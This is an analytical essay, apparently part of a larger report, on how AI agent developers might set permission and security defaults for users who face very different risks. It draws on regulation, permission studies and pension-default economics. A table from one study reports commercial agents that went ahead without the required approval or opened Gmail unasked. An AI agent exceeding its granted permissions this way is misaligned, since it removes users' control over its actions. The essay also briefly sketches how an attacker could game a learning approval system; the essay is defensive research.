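The same inertia can also protect users. Attackers long used macros, small programs inside Office documents, to install malicious software. Office showed a warning, but users could run the macro with one click. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default. The security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022.

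Much of that fall came before the block had reached most users, probably because Microsoft had announced it in February and attackers were preparing. Many attackers switched to other kinds of files, so total attacks didn't fall by two-thirds. Microsoft also paused the change for a few weeks that summer after users complained.

A strict default can interrupt the copying of unsafe settings, as it did in Amazon's cloud storage. Storage folders, called buckets, had always been private by default, but customers kept exposing them by mistake. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new buckets unless the customer removes the block. Someone who copies an old template that tries to make a new bucket public now gets an error. Buckets created before the change kept their old settings.

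An agent's developer could do the same with copied configuration files. If a file would open the agent to the internet without authentication, the agent could refuse to start and explain why. The hobby programmer would lose a few minutes but learn about a setting she hadn't known was in the file.

### What the law requires

Since April 29, 2024, the UK has banned the kind of default password that Mirai exploited. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations, passwords on consumer devices that connect to a network must be unique to each device or chosen by the user. Manufacturers can't use easily guessed series such as "admin1" and "admin2". They must also say how to report security problems and how long they will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

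These rules cover products such as routers, cameras and smart speakers, but not most laptops and desktop computers. They don't apply to an agent that the hobby programmer downloads to her laptop.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, apart from products with their own rules, such as medical devices and cars. Manufacturers must supply these products with a "secure by default configuration" and let users restore it. The only exception is for a tailor-made product, if a business customer has agreed to something else. Where appropriate, security updates must also install automatically unless the user opts out, so fewer installations should stay out of date.

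| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The act enters into force |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| December 11, 2027 | The remaining duties apply, including secure defaults |

A product already on the market before the last date has to meet the new security requirements only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it later. The act also exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a volunteer project could keep a loose default. An agent that people use entirely through a website may also fall outside the act, although the act covers cloud services that a product needs to work. Fines for breaching the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

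The act doesn't specify how strict a secure default must be. Manufacturers must decide that by assessing the risks of the product's intended and reasonably foreseeable use. The maker of a coding agent could argue that hobby programmers don't need a network block, while a regulator could reply that journalists foreseeably use the same product.

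## Can a default be fitted to each user?

An agent's maker would not have to choose between the hobby programmer and the journalist if it could give them different defaults. Michael and Roesner distinguish product-level policies, which apply to all of an agent's users, from user-level policies, which depend on the person. They reviewed 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions and tried five commercial agents.

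### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Of the 21 proposals, twelve try to save users effort, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language. Eleven express the rules in a precise, formal way. Twelve enforce them with ordinary code or the user's own decisions, which is more predictable than asking a model whether an action is allowed. No proposal does all of this, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

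Michael and Roesner found different problems in the commercial agents, which they tried in May and June 2026:

| Agent | Problem |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT in chat mode | It asked about every action that needed permission, and users couldn't approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT in agent mode | Users couldn't set permissions for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking |
| Claude's chat app | Under the setting "Needs approval", it sometimes went ahead without asking, for example to create an email draft |
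| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Users couldn't take back access to a folder within a session |
| Codex | Automatic review was either on or off for every tool in a session |

Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or adjust. That choice doesn't adapt to individual users. For example, a Codex user who trusted the reviewer with her code but not with her email had to accept it for both or neither. Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from outside, and some details have probably changed since.

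### Sorting people by job

An organisation can give different defaults to people in different jobs. The hospital administrator could let nurses use an agent for rosters but not payments, let accounts clerks prepare payments but not read patient records, and let engineers run commands on a test server. He already knows who does which job, so he doesn't have to collect new information about his staff.

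He can also make these settings floors, which matters when the person using an agent isn't the one who would be harmed. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which deals with many people who want different things. Customers shouldn't be able to set their own permissions, because a dishonest one could use the agent to do something the company forbids. Similarly, a clerk in a hurry shouldn't be able to turn off a protection that exists for patients.

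However, a person's job is only a rough guide to the threats they face. A nurse whose former husband is stalking her gets the same default as every other nurse, and she may not want to tell her employer why she needs a different one. The administrator also looks after the hospital's interests, which may differ from hers, for example over activity logs.

People without an administrator need some other method, since their subscription plan is a poor guide to the threats they face.

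### Asking at setup

A developer could instead make users choose before the agent starts work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests in *Deciding by Default* (2013) that active choice may be best when people want to choose, can learn from choosing and are in different situations. A common default has advantages in complex and unfamiliar areas. Agent permissions fit both descriptions, so the developer has to ask a question that people can answer without understanding the technology.

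"Should the agent have network access?" fails this test. When the user opens a folder, the agent could ask this instead:

> Would it cause serious trouble for you or anyone else if a stranger read the files in this folder?
>
> Yes / No / Not sure

Answering "Yes" or "Not sure" would turn off network access while the agent works in that folder, and answering "No" would allow common library sites. The hobby programmer can answer this about her game, and the journalist can give different answers for her sources' messages and her holiday plans. Neither has to decide whether anyone is likely to attack her, and the developer doesn't learn why the files matter.

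The answer can still be wrong. Someone who is eager to start may click "No" without thinking, and a folder that held nothing important in March may contain leaked documents in June. The agent could ask again when the contents change, but if it asks often, people will stop reading the question.

People may also not know how much supervision they want until they have used an agent for a while. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at important milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. A beginner might not know what the milestones are. A setup question is therefore better for finding out what the user could lose, which she may know on the first day, than how often she wants to be interrupted.

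### Predicting what the user would allow

Another approach is to learn from the user's decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had about 200 people in the US imagine they were training a personal assistant. For each task, participants decided whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no just for now and be asked again next time.

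Wu and colleagues then built a predictor from two parts. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, processes the user's earlier decisions, along with their age group, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. A second program finds people who made similar decisions and predicts that the user will decide the same way, much as an online shop recommends products. When the second program's prediction has high confidence, the language model also receives it.

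The predictor improved as it saw more of a user's decisions:

| Tasks in the user's history | Correct predictions | Requests it allowed among those the user would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The first row matters most for defaults, because a default has the most influence when a user is new and has no history. The predictor also performed worst there. Participants had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so a program that allowed every request would have been slightly more accurate than the predictor without history. But that program would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private, so the predictor was still more useful.

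If the predictor decides only when it is very confident, its accuracy rises to 94.4%, but it then decides just 25.9% of requests and leaves the rest to the user.

Wu and colleagues also limited the test to requests that people had answered with "always" or "never", leaving out those where they asked to be consulted again. Participants gave that answer more than half the time when the task needed the data. A newer language model might do better than o3-mini, but it can't predict a decision that the user hasn't made yet.

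The predictor was right over 90% of the time for about a third of users, but only about 70% of the time on average for the least predictable fifth. It was right 49% of the time for one person, who freely shared travel and health data but usually refused to share financial and shopping data.

It was also most accurate on the data that mattered least. Its predictions about hobbies and fitness goals were all correct, compared with 59% for payment details and 64% for employment details. Its errors on payment details were mostly overcautious, and it refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. But it allowed more than a quarter of the requests for travel history that users would have refused, a mistake that could reveal where the journalist met a source.

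Even a perfect predictor of people's choices would copy their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed the assistant needed the data it asked for, they shared the data 78% of the time.

### Learning from approvals

Shukla and colleagues apply a similar idea to programming. Their agent, Hedwig, scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has refused similar actions. High-scoring actions go ahead silently, mid-scoring ones go ahead but appear in a summary, and low-scoring ones need approval. The developer can also set rules that override the scores, such as a ban on changing a certain folder, and can withdraw trust from one part of a project without starting again.

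Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. Another model judged which of 11 operations each developer would want to approve:

| Developer | Operations that needed approval | What Hedwig did | What Claude Code did with written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked about all 4, plus 2 others | Asked about 2 of the 4 |
| Permissive | None | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

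Hedwig was safer for the cautious developer and more annoying for the permissive one. This is weak evidence, because each system ran only once per developer and Hedwig had already trained on each developer's invented decisions. Shukla and colleagues haven't tested it with real users.

Approval fatigue would also be a problem with real users. Hedwig treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the user wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve well over 90% of prompts, so many of them would probably qualify, including those who have stopped reading the prompts. The product would then remove the remaining prompts for the people who were already the least attentive. An attacker might also exploit the learning, for example with a library that makes the agent contact the same harmless-looking address 50 times before sending anything private there.

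A deliberate choice is better evidence of what someone wants. Salerno and colleagues note that Codex and the command-line version of Copilot distinguish between approving one action and giving broader permission for a session or longer. A predictor could learn from the broader choices alone, as Wu and colleagues did when they used only "always" and "never". But it would have much less data, and people sometimes give broad permission just to stop the prompts.

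### Rules that users write

If past decisions are a poor guide, users could state their wishes in advance. In Yan's experiment, in which people supervised an agent through a simulated day, a third group of 35 people did this. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

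The rules did worse than both of the other arrangements at stopping the agent from going beyond its task:

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model reviews actions and refers some to the user | 53.9% | 10 |
| The user's own rules decide | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After Yan corrected for making several comparisons, only the gap between the rules and approving every action remained statistically reliable.

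Participants rarely used their rules to decide in advance what the agent could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

They also accepted 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people without rules. This was partly because the people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and then didn't see a prompt. But that doesn't fully explain the difference, because people with rules blocked fewer actions in total, even counting automatic blocks. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel protected, though Yan didn't ask them why they approved.

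The rules may also have been too broad. A user who bans all spending can't have the agent book the taxi she asked for, and "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task needed. The task never required the agent to read private information, so banning that would not have blocked anything necessary. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that rule and only ten chose "never". They couldn't know what the agent would try, so it was reasonable to choose "ask" and decide later.

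Yan suggests showing users examples of what each rule would do before they choose. The agent could also propose a narrower rule after several similar approvals, such as allowing emails to one colleague but still asking about new recipients. The user could reject the proposal, and if a tired user accepted it without reading, the permission would cover only one recipient.

### Personalised defaults in law

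*Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (Porat and Strahilevitz, 2014) proposes tailoring defaults to each person in contracts, inheritance and other areas of law, so that people who never choose still get a default that suits them. It cites research in which 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers. The law could take such differences into account when dividing the property of people who die without a will.

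Porat and Strahilevitz use the term "crude default" for a rule based on one easily observed trait, such as gender. They warn that such a rule can be imprecise and reinforce stereotypes. They prefer granular defaults, which combine many facts about a person. They would give a small group plenty of information and time to choose for themselves, then give everyone else the choices of the group members most like them.

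This could help with agents because the small group would choose carefully, unlike someone clicking through her fiftieth prompt. A developer could pay a few hundred users to learn what each setting does, then record their choices. But the journalist would benefit only if the group included people who face threats like hers and the developer could tell that she resembled them.

To fit a default to each user, the developer would need sensitive information. According to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, Sunstein conceded that personalised defaults require an enormous amount of data, some of it private, and suggested having people actively choose their privacy settings. *Personalized Privacy* (Birnhack, 2020) replies to Porat and Strahilevitz by appealing to people's right to decide what happens to data about them.

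Many people may not want defaults fitted to them. Sunstein (2014) reports in *Choosing Not to Choose* that most people he surveyed preferred making their own choices to predictive shopping, in which a seller uses their past choices to decide what they will buy. This finding may not apply to security, since people may be happier to let someone else choose a network setting than a purchase.

A person's needs can also change. Porat and Strahilevitz reply that preferences depend partly on personality, which is fairly stable in adulthood, and that anyone can reject the personalised default. This is a reasonable answer for risk tolerance but not for exposure to adversaries, because that exposure can change without the user noticing that the old default no longer fits.

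### Why a list of exposed people is dangerous

An agent with access to a mailbox could probably guess that its user is a journalist, a dissident or a woman planning to leave her husband. Such people may need to hide these facts more than any others. If the developer stores the guess, anyone who steals or legally demands its records can find out who has something to protect.

The guesses would often be wrong too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 users faces an attacker who targets them personally. A classifier identifies 90% of these users but also flags 5% of everyone else:

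| Out of 1,000,000 users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Not targeted (999,000) | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Fewer than 2% of the people who got the strict default would need it, and many of the rest would probably turn it off. Another 100 people who face a serious attacker would be left with the ordinary settings. Yet a list of the people who got the strict default would be valuable to an attacker, who could ignore the other 95% of users and still find nine in ten of the people worth targeting.

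The developer could run the classifier on the user's device and keep no central record. This would protect her from a data theft at the company, but not from a partner who picks up her laptop and notices that her agent has become unusually strict.

### Defaults that depend on the action

A developer can avoid these problems by classifying actions instead of people. The agent could carry out anything that is easy to undo and apply stricter checks to the rest. People with more to lose would often get more protection, because more of what they do is hard to reverse.

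Such a default might look like this:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Default for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Yes | Go ahead |
| Delete a file | Only if a copy exists | Move it to a bin for 30 days |
| Email a regular contact | No, once it is sent | Wait 30 seconds, with a cancel button |
| Email an attachment to a new address | No | Ask, showing the recipient and the file |
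| Pay a new supplier | Rarely | Ask, showing the recipient and the amount |

The hobby programmer would rarely see a prompt, because her agent mostly makes edits. The hospital clerk would see one when a new supplier sends an invoice, and the journalist would see one if a hijacked agent tried to email her documents to a stranger. The countdown is based on Yan's proposal to use one for reversible actions. The bin makes a deletion reversible, so the agent doesn't have to ask about it.

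This resembles what careful users already do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Some interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

Defaults can also depend on the kind of data. Nearly all the participants in the study by Wu and colleagues made the same decision about their music listening history, so one default would suit almost everyone. They were split almost evenly on account credentials and employment details, so a common default would be wrong for about half of them and the agent has a better reason to ask each user.

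But the type of action doesn't always show how much is at stake. A program that checks only the recipient may treat an email to a restaurant and an email that names a source the same way. And an undo button works only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the journalist's agent runs overnight, the 30 seconds will pass while she is asleep, so the agent should hold such messages until morning.

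Software also has to sort actions into the right categories. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their names and descriptions, then simulated a ban on each type of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which an attacker could write. A developer who uses such a model still needs a sandbox to stop actions that the model puts in the wrong category.

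## How would one work out the best default for a mixed population?

Even when a default varies by action, the developer still has to decide how strict to make it. If an agent holds each email for 30 seconds before sending it, the hobby programmer may find the wait annoying while the journalist finds it far too short. The developer has to weigh many small annoyances against a few large losses. Economists have studied a similar problem in pension plans, where no single contribution rate suits everyone, and much of their reasoning applies to agents.

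### Making everyone choose

One alternative to picking a good default is to have none. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large US financial company that had done this unintentionally. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) retirement plan. Anyone who ignored the form stayed out of the plan, but the company didn't publicise this, and only about 5% didn't return it. The company then replaced the form with a phone number that employees could call if they wanted to join.

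Three months after starting work, 69% of the employees who had received the form were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired a year later. The later group took 30 months to reach 69%. The deadline didn't seem to make people careless, since they chose contribution rates close to those similar employees later reached without it. The company changed other plan features at the same time, but Carroll and colleagues think those changes made joining more attractive for the later group, so the form's effect may have been larger than these figures suggest.

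Reminders seem to do much less. Carroll and colleagues also looked at a survey that asked employees who weren't in their company's plan when they intended to join. Of the 123 people who answered, 3.3% joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of the 1,380 who didn't answer. The 3.3% is only four people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a banner about an unreviewed setting would achieve less than an agent that waits for an answer.

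### When a forced choice is best

Carroll and colleagues modeled when an employer should require employees to choose a contribution rate. Each employee has an ideal rate and incurs a loss in every period spent at a different one. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so someone four percentage points from their ideal rate loses four times as much as someone two points away. Changing the rate takes more effort at some times than at others, so it is reasonable to wait for a quiet week. But people also give too much weight to the present, so they wait longer than is good for them.

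Procrastination harms people most when their ideal setting is moderately far from the default. If it is close, they lose little by staying, and if it is very far, they lose so much that they switch at once. In between, they keep losing a noticeable amount, but never enough to make them switch that day.

The best arrangement depends on how much people procrastinate and how much their ideal rates differ:

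| Tendency to procrastinate | Ideal rates are similar | Ideal rates differ widely |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | A default in the middle | A default towards one end, so that people far from it switch quickly |
| Moderate | A default in the middle | A forced choice |
| Severe | A forced choice | A forced choice |

These results apply only if people know better than their employer what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of how much to save, but not of how to invest the money, so they would keep a default for investments. An agent's user also knows more than the developer about some things and less about others. The journalist has a better idea of what would happen if a stranger read her files, but a worse idea of which commands could send them out.

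The model also relies on people acting sooner when the default suits them badly. The company's records support this for pensions, since employees who wanted to save more joined the plan sooner. Security is different because users notice settings mostly when they are strict. A permissive default could suit the journalist worse than anyone else and still give them no more reason than other users to open the settings page.

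### When nobody knows why people stay

In 2003, the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed the simpler rule of choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (2015), Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov compared several explanations of why employees keep a default, such as effort, procrastination and inattention. The best default contribution rate was much the same under each explanation, and their results favoured minimising opt-outs.

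Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, found that this agreement breaks down once the employer can also force a choice. People who keep a default that suits them badly behave as if leaving it were expensive. Goldin and Reck call this apparent expense the as-if cost. An economist can estimate it from what people do, but can't tell from their behaviour how much of it is real:

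real cost of switching = π × as-if cost

π is a share between 0 and 1. If people keep the default because switching really is that unpleasant, π is 1 and they are right to stay. If they forgot the setting exists, π is 0 and staying is a mistake. Procrastination falls in between, because the effort is real but people exaggerate it.

Forcing a choice is the best policy when π is low enough and the worst when π is high enough. In the high case, it makes everyone go to the trouble of choosing, which many had good reason to avoid, so employers should usually choose the default that the fewest people would opt out of.

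Goldin and Reck applied this to one company's pension plan. The average as-if cost was about $2,028 for an employee earning $40,000. Forcing a choice was best if less than 8% of that cost, or $162, was real. For this employee, $162 is more than eight hours' pay, and choosing a contribution rate probably takes much less time than that, which favours forcing a choice.

But forcing a choice is also riskier. Compared with everyone getting their preferred rate without effort, it cost employees between nothing and 4.4% of a year's pay, depending on π. The default that the fewest employees opted out of cost them between 0.4% and 0.5%, whatever π was.

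People who are forced to choose may also choose badly. In the same plan, forcing a choice was no longer best at any value of π if employees choosing for themselves would save about 7% too little on average. Many users of agents probably understand network access less well than employees understand saving, so a developer should be more cautious about forcing them to choose.

Goldin and Reck point out that minimising opt-outs also has a weakness, because it ignores people who would keep either of two defaults, even though they are the ones who have to live with the developer's choice.

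### Penalty defaults

Another way to force a choice is to set a default so unattractive that almost everyone opts out. Goldin and Reck imagine, for example, a law that takes the entire estate of anyone who dies without a will.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called such a rule a "penalty default" in a 1989 article on gaps in contracts. They argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap with a term that one party doesn't want, so that this party has to reveal information the other needs. One of their examples is a miller whose mill stands idle until a carrier delivers a part. If the carrier owes only ordinary damages by default, the miller has to mention the idle mill to negotiate higher damages for a delay. The carrier then knows how much a delay would cost, and can take more care or charge more.

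An agent's developer usually has the information the user needs. A law could make the developer pay for thefts committed through the agent's network access unless it had explained the danger and the user had accepted it. This "penalty default" would give the developer a reason to explain. But US banks also disliked the default that stopped them from charging overdraft fees, and they got many customers to opt out of it without teaching them much. A penalty default therefore needs rules about what counts as an explanation.

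A default can also make users reveal things about themselves. Under a permissive default, the journalist is in the miller's position, because asking for protection shows that she may have a lot at stake. Under a strict default, people with little to lose identify themselves instead.

### A model with three groups of users

The pension models don't include a small group of people who could lose a thousand times as much as everyone else. A simpler model can show what difference such a group makes.

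Suppose an agent has one permissive setting and one strict setting, and the strict one stops every attack. For a group of *n* similar users:

- *L* is each user's expected loss under the permissive setting.
- *c* is the friction of the strict setting, meaning the time and features it costs each user.
- *k* is the cost of switching from one setting to the other.
- *s* is the share of the group that switches.

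Someone who stays with a permissive default bears *L*, while someone who leaves it pays *k* and then bears *c*. Under a strict default, it is the other way round. The total cost for the group is therefore:

permissive default: n[(1 − s)L + s(c + k)]

strict default: n[(1 − s)c + s(L + k)]

Take 1,000 invented users, and measure everything in dollars a year. The strict setting costs each of them 50 in friction, and switching costs 5:

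| Group | Users | Expected loss under the permissive setting | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed, like the hobby programmer | 900 | 10 | Permissive |
| Moderately exposed, like a hospital clerk | 90 | 200 | Strict |
| Most exposed, like the journalist | 10 | 20,000 | Strict |

If nobody switches, the permissive default leads to a total loss of 9,000 + 18,000 + 200,000 = 227,000, and the ten most exposed users bear 88% of it. The strict default leads to a total loss of 1,000 × 50 = 50,000, even though it is the wrong setting for nine users in ten.

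If everyone who would gain by switching does so, the permissive default becomes the better one, with losses of 14,500 compared with 18,500 for the strict one. Everyone ends up with the right setting either way, so the difference comes only from how many people have to switch, which is 100 under the permissive default and 900 under the strict one.

### Who switches by mistake

Neither of those cases is realistic. Many exposed people don't turn on optional protection, and some people turn off protection they need. The table adds three cases in which only some users switch:

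| Who switches | Permissive default | Strict default |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 227,000 | 50,000 |
| Everyone who would gain | 14,500 | 18,500 |
| Half of the most exposed, and nobody else | 127,275 | |
| 80% of the least exposed, and nobody else | | 24,800 |
| 80% of the least exposed, and three of the ten most exposed | | 84,665 |

If nobody leaves the strict default, the permissive default does better only if at least nine of the ten most exposed users opt in. This is true whether or not the moderately exposed users opt in.

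The strict default is also sensitive to a few users' mistakes. If three of the ten turn it off by mistake, the total rises by almost 60,000, which is more than the friction of keeping all 1,000 users on the strict setting. If five turn it off, the total is 124,575, about the same as under the permissive default when five of the ten fail to opt in.

The developer therefore needs to know whether the most exposed people are more likely to mistakenly leave protection off or to mistakenly turn it off. Mistakes by the other users matter much less. A hobby programmer who needlessly keeps the strict setting loses 35 compared with switching.

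Counting opt-outs would be misleading here. In the partial cases, five people leave the permissive default and 720 leave the strict one, so Thaler and Sunstein's rule favours the permissive default. But that default leads to a loss of 127,275, compared with 24,800 for the strict one. The rule works best when people's needs are spread evenly around a typical user and a setting that is too loose does about as much harm as one that is too strict. In this example, the wrong setting causes a loss of 40 for the programmer and 19,950 for the journalist, before counting any loss from switching.

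A forced choice would cost 19,000 if everyone chose correctly, including a decision cost of 5 for each of the 1,000 users. If one of the ten most exposed users chose the permissive setting, the total would rise to 38,950. Two such mistakes would raise it to 58,900, more than the cost of a strict default that nobody changes.

This example has the same ambiguity that Goldin and Reck describe. A clerk who stays with the permissive setting could cut her costs from 200 to 55, including 5 for switching, so she acts as if switching cost at least 150. If switching really costs her 150, forcing her to choose gains her nothing, but starting her on the strict setting saves her 150 because she doesn't have to switch. A developer who has good reason to think a group needs protection can therefore turn it on by default for that group without knowing why its members would have failed to turn it on themselves.

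### When other people bear the loss

So far the losses have fallen on the users themselves. Let *e* be the expected spillover harm that each user on the permissive setting does to others, for example through malicious code in the hobby programmer's library. Leaving aside the cost of switching, the permissive setting is better for the programmer and everyone else together only if:

10 + e < 50

If *e* is above 40, even the least exposed users should stay on the strict setting. If 2,000 people install her library, an expected loss of two cents each is enough to reach that figure. With the cost of switching included, the threshold is 35 if she starts on the strict setting and 45 if she starts on the permissive one.

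She would probably still leave the strict default, because leaving cuts her own costs from 50 to 15. Suppose *e* is 100 for the least exposed users and 80% of them, or 720 people, leave. The total cost under the strict default then rises from 50,000 to 96,800. When users bore their own losses, the same switching cut the total to 24,800.

Changing the default can't solve this problem, because she gains by choosing the permissive setting whatever the default is. The developer could require at least this protection for actions that affect other people, such as publishing a library, and let her choose the settings for everything else. It could also reduce the friction of the strict setting. If the friction were below 15, she would have no reason to switch.

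The journalist's expected loss of 20,000 doesn't include spillover harm, such as what might happen to her source. That harm makes a mistake worse but doesn't change which setting is better for her.

### What the model leaves out

The formulas give users only two settings, but some people work around a strict one. If the hospital's agent refuses to open a patient's record, a clerk might paste the record into a personal account with another company, where the hospital's protections don't apply. Suppose nine of the 90 moderately exposed users do this and their expected loss rises to 2,000 each. In the case where 80% of the least exposed users opt out, the total rises from 24,800 to 42,350. The developer wouldn't see this in its own figures, because those nine people still have the strict setting.

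Strict settings can also harm someone directly. For example, an abusive husband could read an activity log that his wife can't delete, and the harm to her could be far more than 50.

A developer can often offer a setting between the two extremes. Suppose a moderate setting adds 15 in friction per user and prevents 90% of each user's expected loss. If nobody switches, friction and expected loss total 37,700 across all users, less than under either of the other defaults. If the ten most exposed users then turn on the strict setting, the total falls to 18,100. But the journalist may take the moderate setting as a recommendation and keep it, which leaves her own total at 2,015 instead of 50.

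The most exposed users' expected loss, set here at 20,000, is the hardest number to estimate. If nobody switches, the permissive and strict defaults do equally well when that loss is 2,300, and the permissive default does better when it is lower. Few developers could estimate to within a factor of ten how likely a journalist is to face a targeted attack or how much it would harm her. The number of such users is just as uncertain.

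Uncertainty about the loss doesn't by itself favour either default. The total rises in proportion to *L*, so a developer who wants to minimise the expected total can use the average of the plausible values of *L*, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *L* is 2,000 and a 10% chance that it is 182,000. The average is still 20,000, so the strict default is better if nobody switches, even though there is a 90% chance that the permissive default would have produced a lower total.

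Friction is much easier to measure than losses, so a developer that counts only what it can measure will tend to choose a default that is too loose.

### Total harm or the worst off

All these comparisons add everyone's losses together, which assumes that a loss matters equally whoever bears it. In the original example, this assumption makes little difference if nobody switches away from the default, because the strict default produces lower losses both in total and for the most exposed users.

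Now suppose only one user in the 1,000 is as exposed as the journalist, 90 are like the clerk, and 909 are like the hobby programmer. If nobody switches, the total expected loss is 47,090 under the permissive default and 50,000 under the strict one. The permissive total is lower, but that default leaves the journalist with an expected loss of 20,000 to save each programmer 40. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off person would choose the strict default, because nobody's expected loss exceeds 50 under it.

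A developer can also take a position between the two by giving extra weight to the losses of people who stand to lose the most. Goldin and Reck mention that economists who study taxation use weights like this to express how much they value equality. Here, the strict default is better if the journalist's losses count for about 15% more than anyone else's.

Caring only about the worst off can lead to extreme conclusions. With a million hobby programmers and one journalist, the strict default would increase the programmers' combined losses by 40 million compared with the permissive one and reduce the journalist's by about 20,000. If these losses were only financial, it would be far cheaper to use the permissive default and compensate her.

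Money can't compensate a source for years in prison. Some people would also say that no number of short delays could be as bad as a prison sentence. A developer who agrees with them can't work out the best default by putting a price on the sentence and adding it to the total.

The two aims conflict less if people who don't need the strict setting can easily turn it off. Suppose 700 of the 909 programmers do so and everyone else keeps it. The total burden under the strict default is then 25,500, a little over half the total under the permissive default when nobody switches, and the journalist still bears only 50. Making the setting easier to turn off helps only if the journalist keeps it on, since turning it off by mistake would add almost 20,000 to the total.
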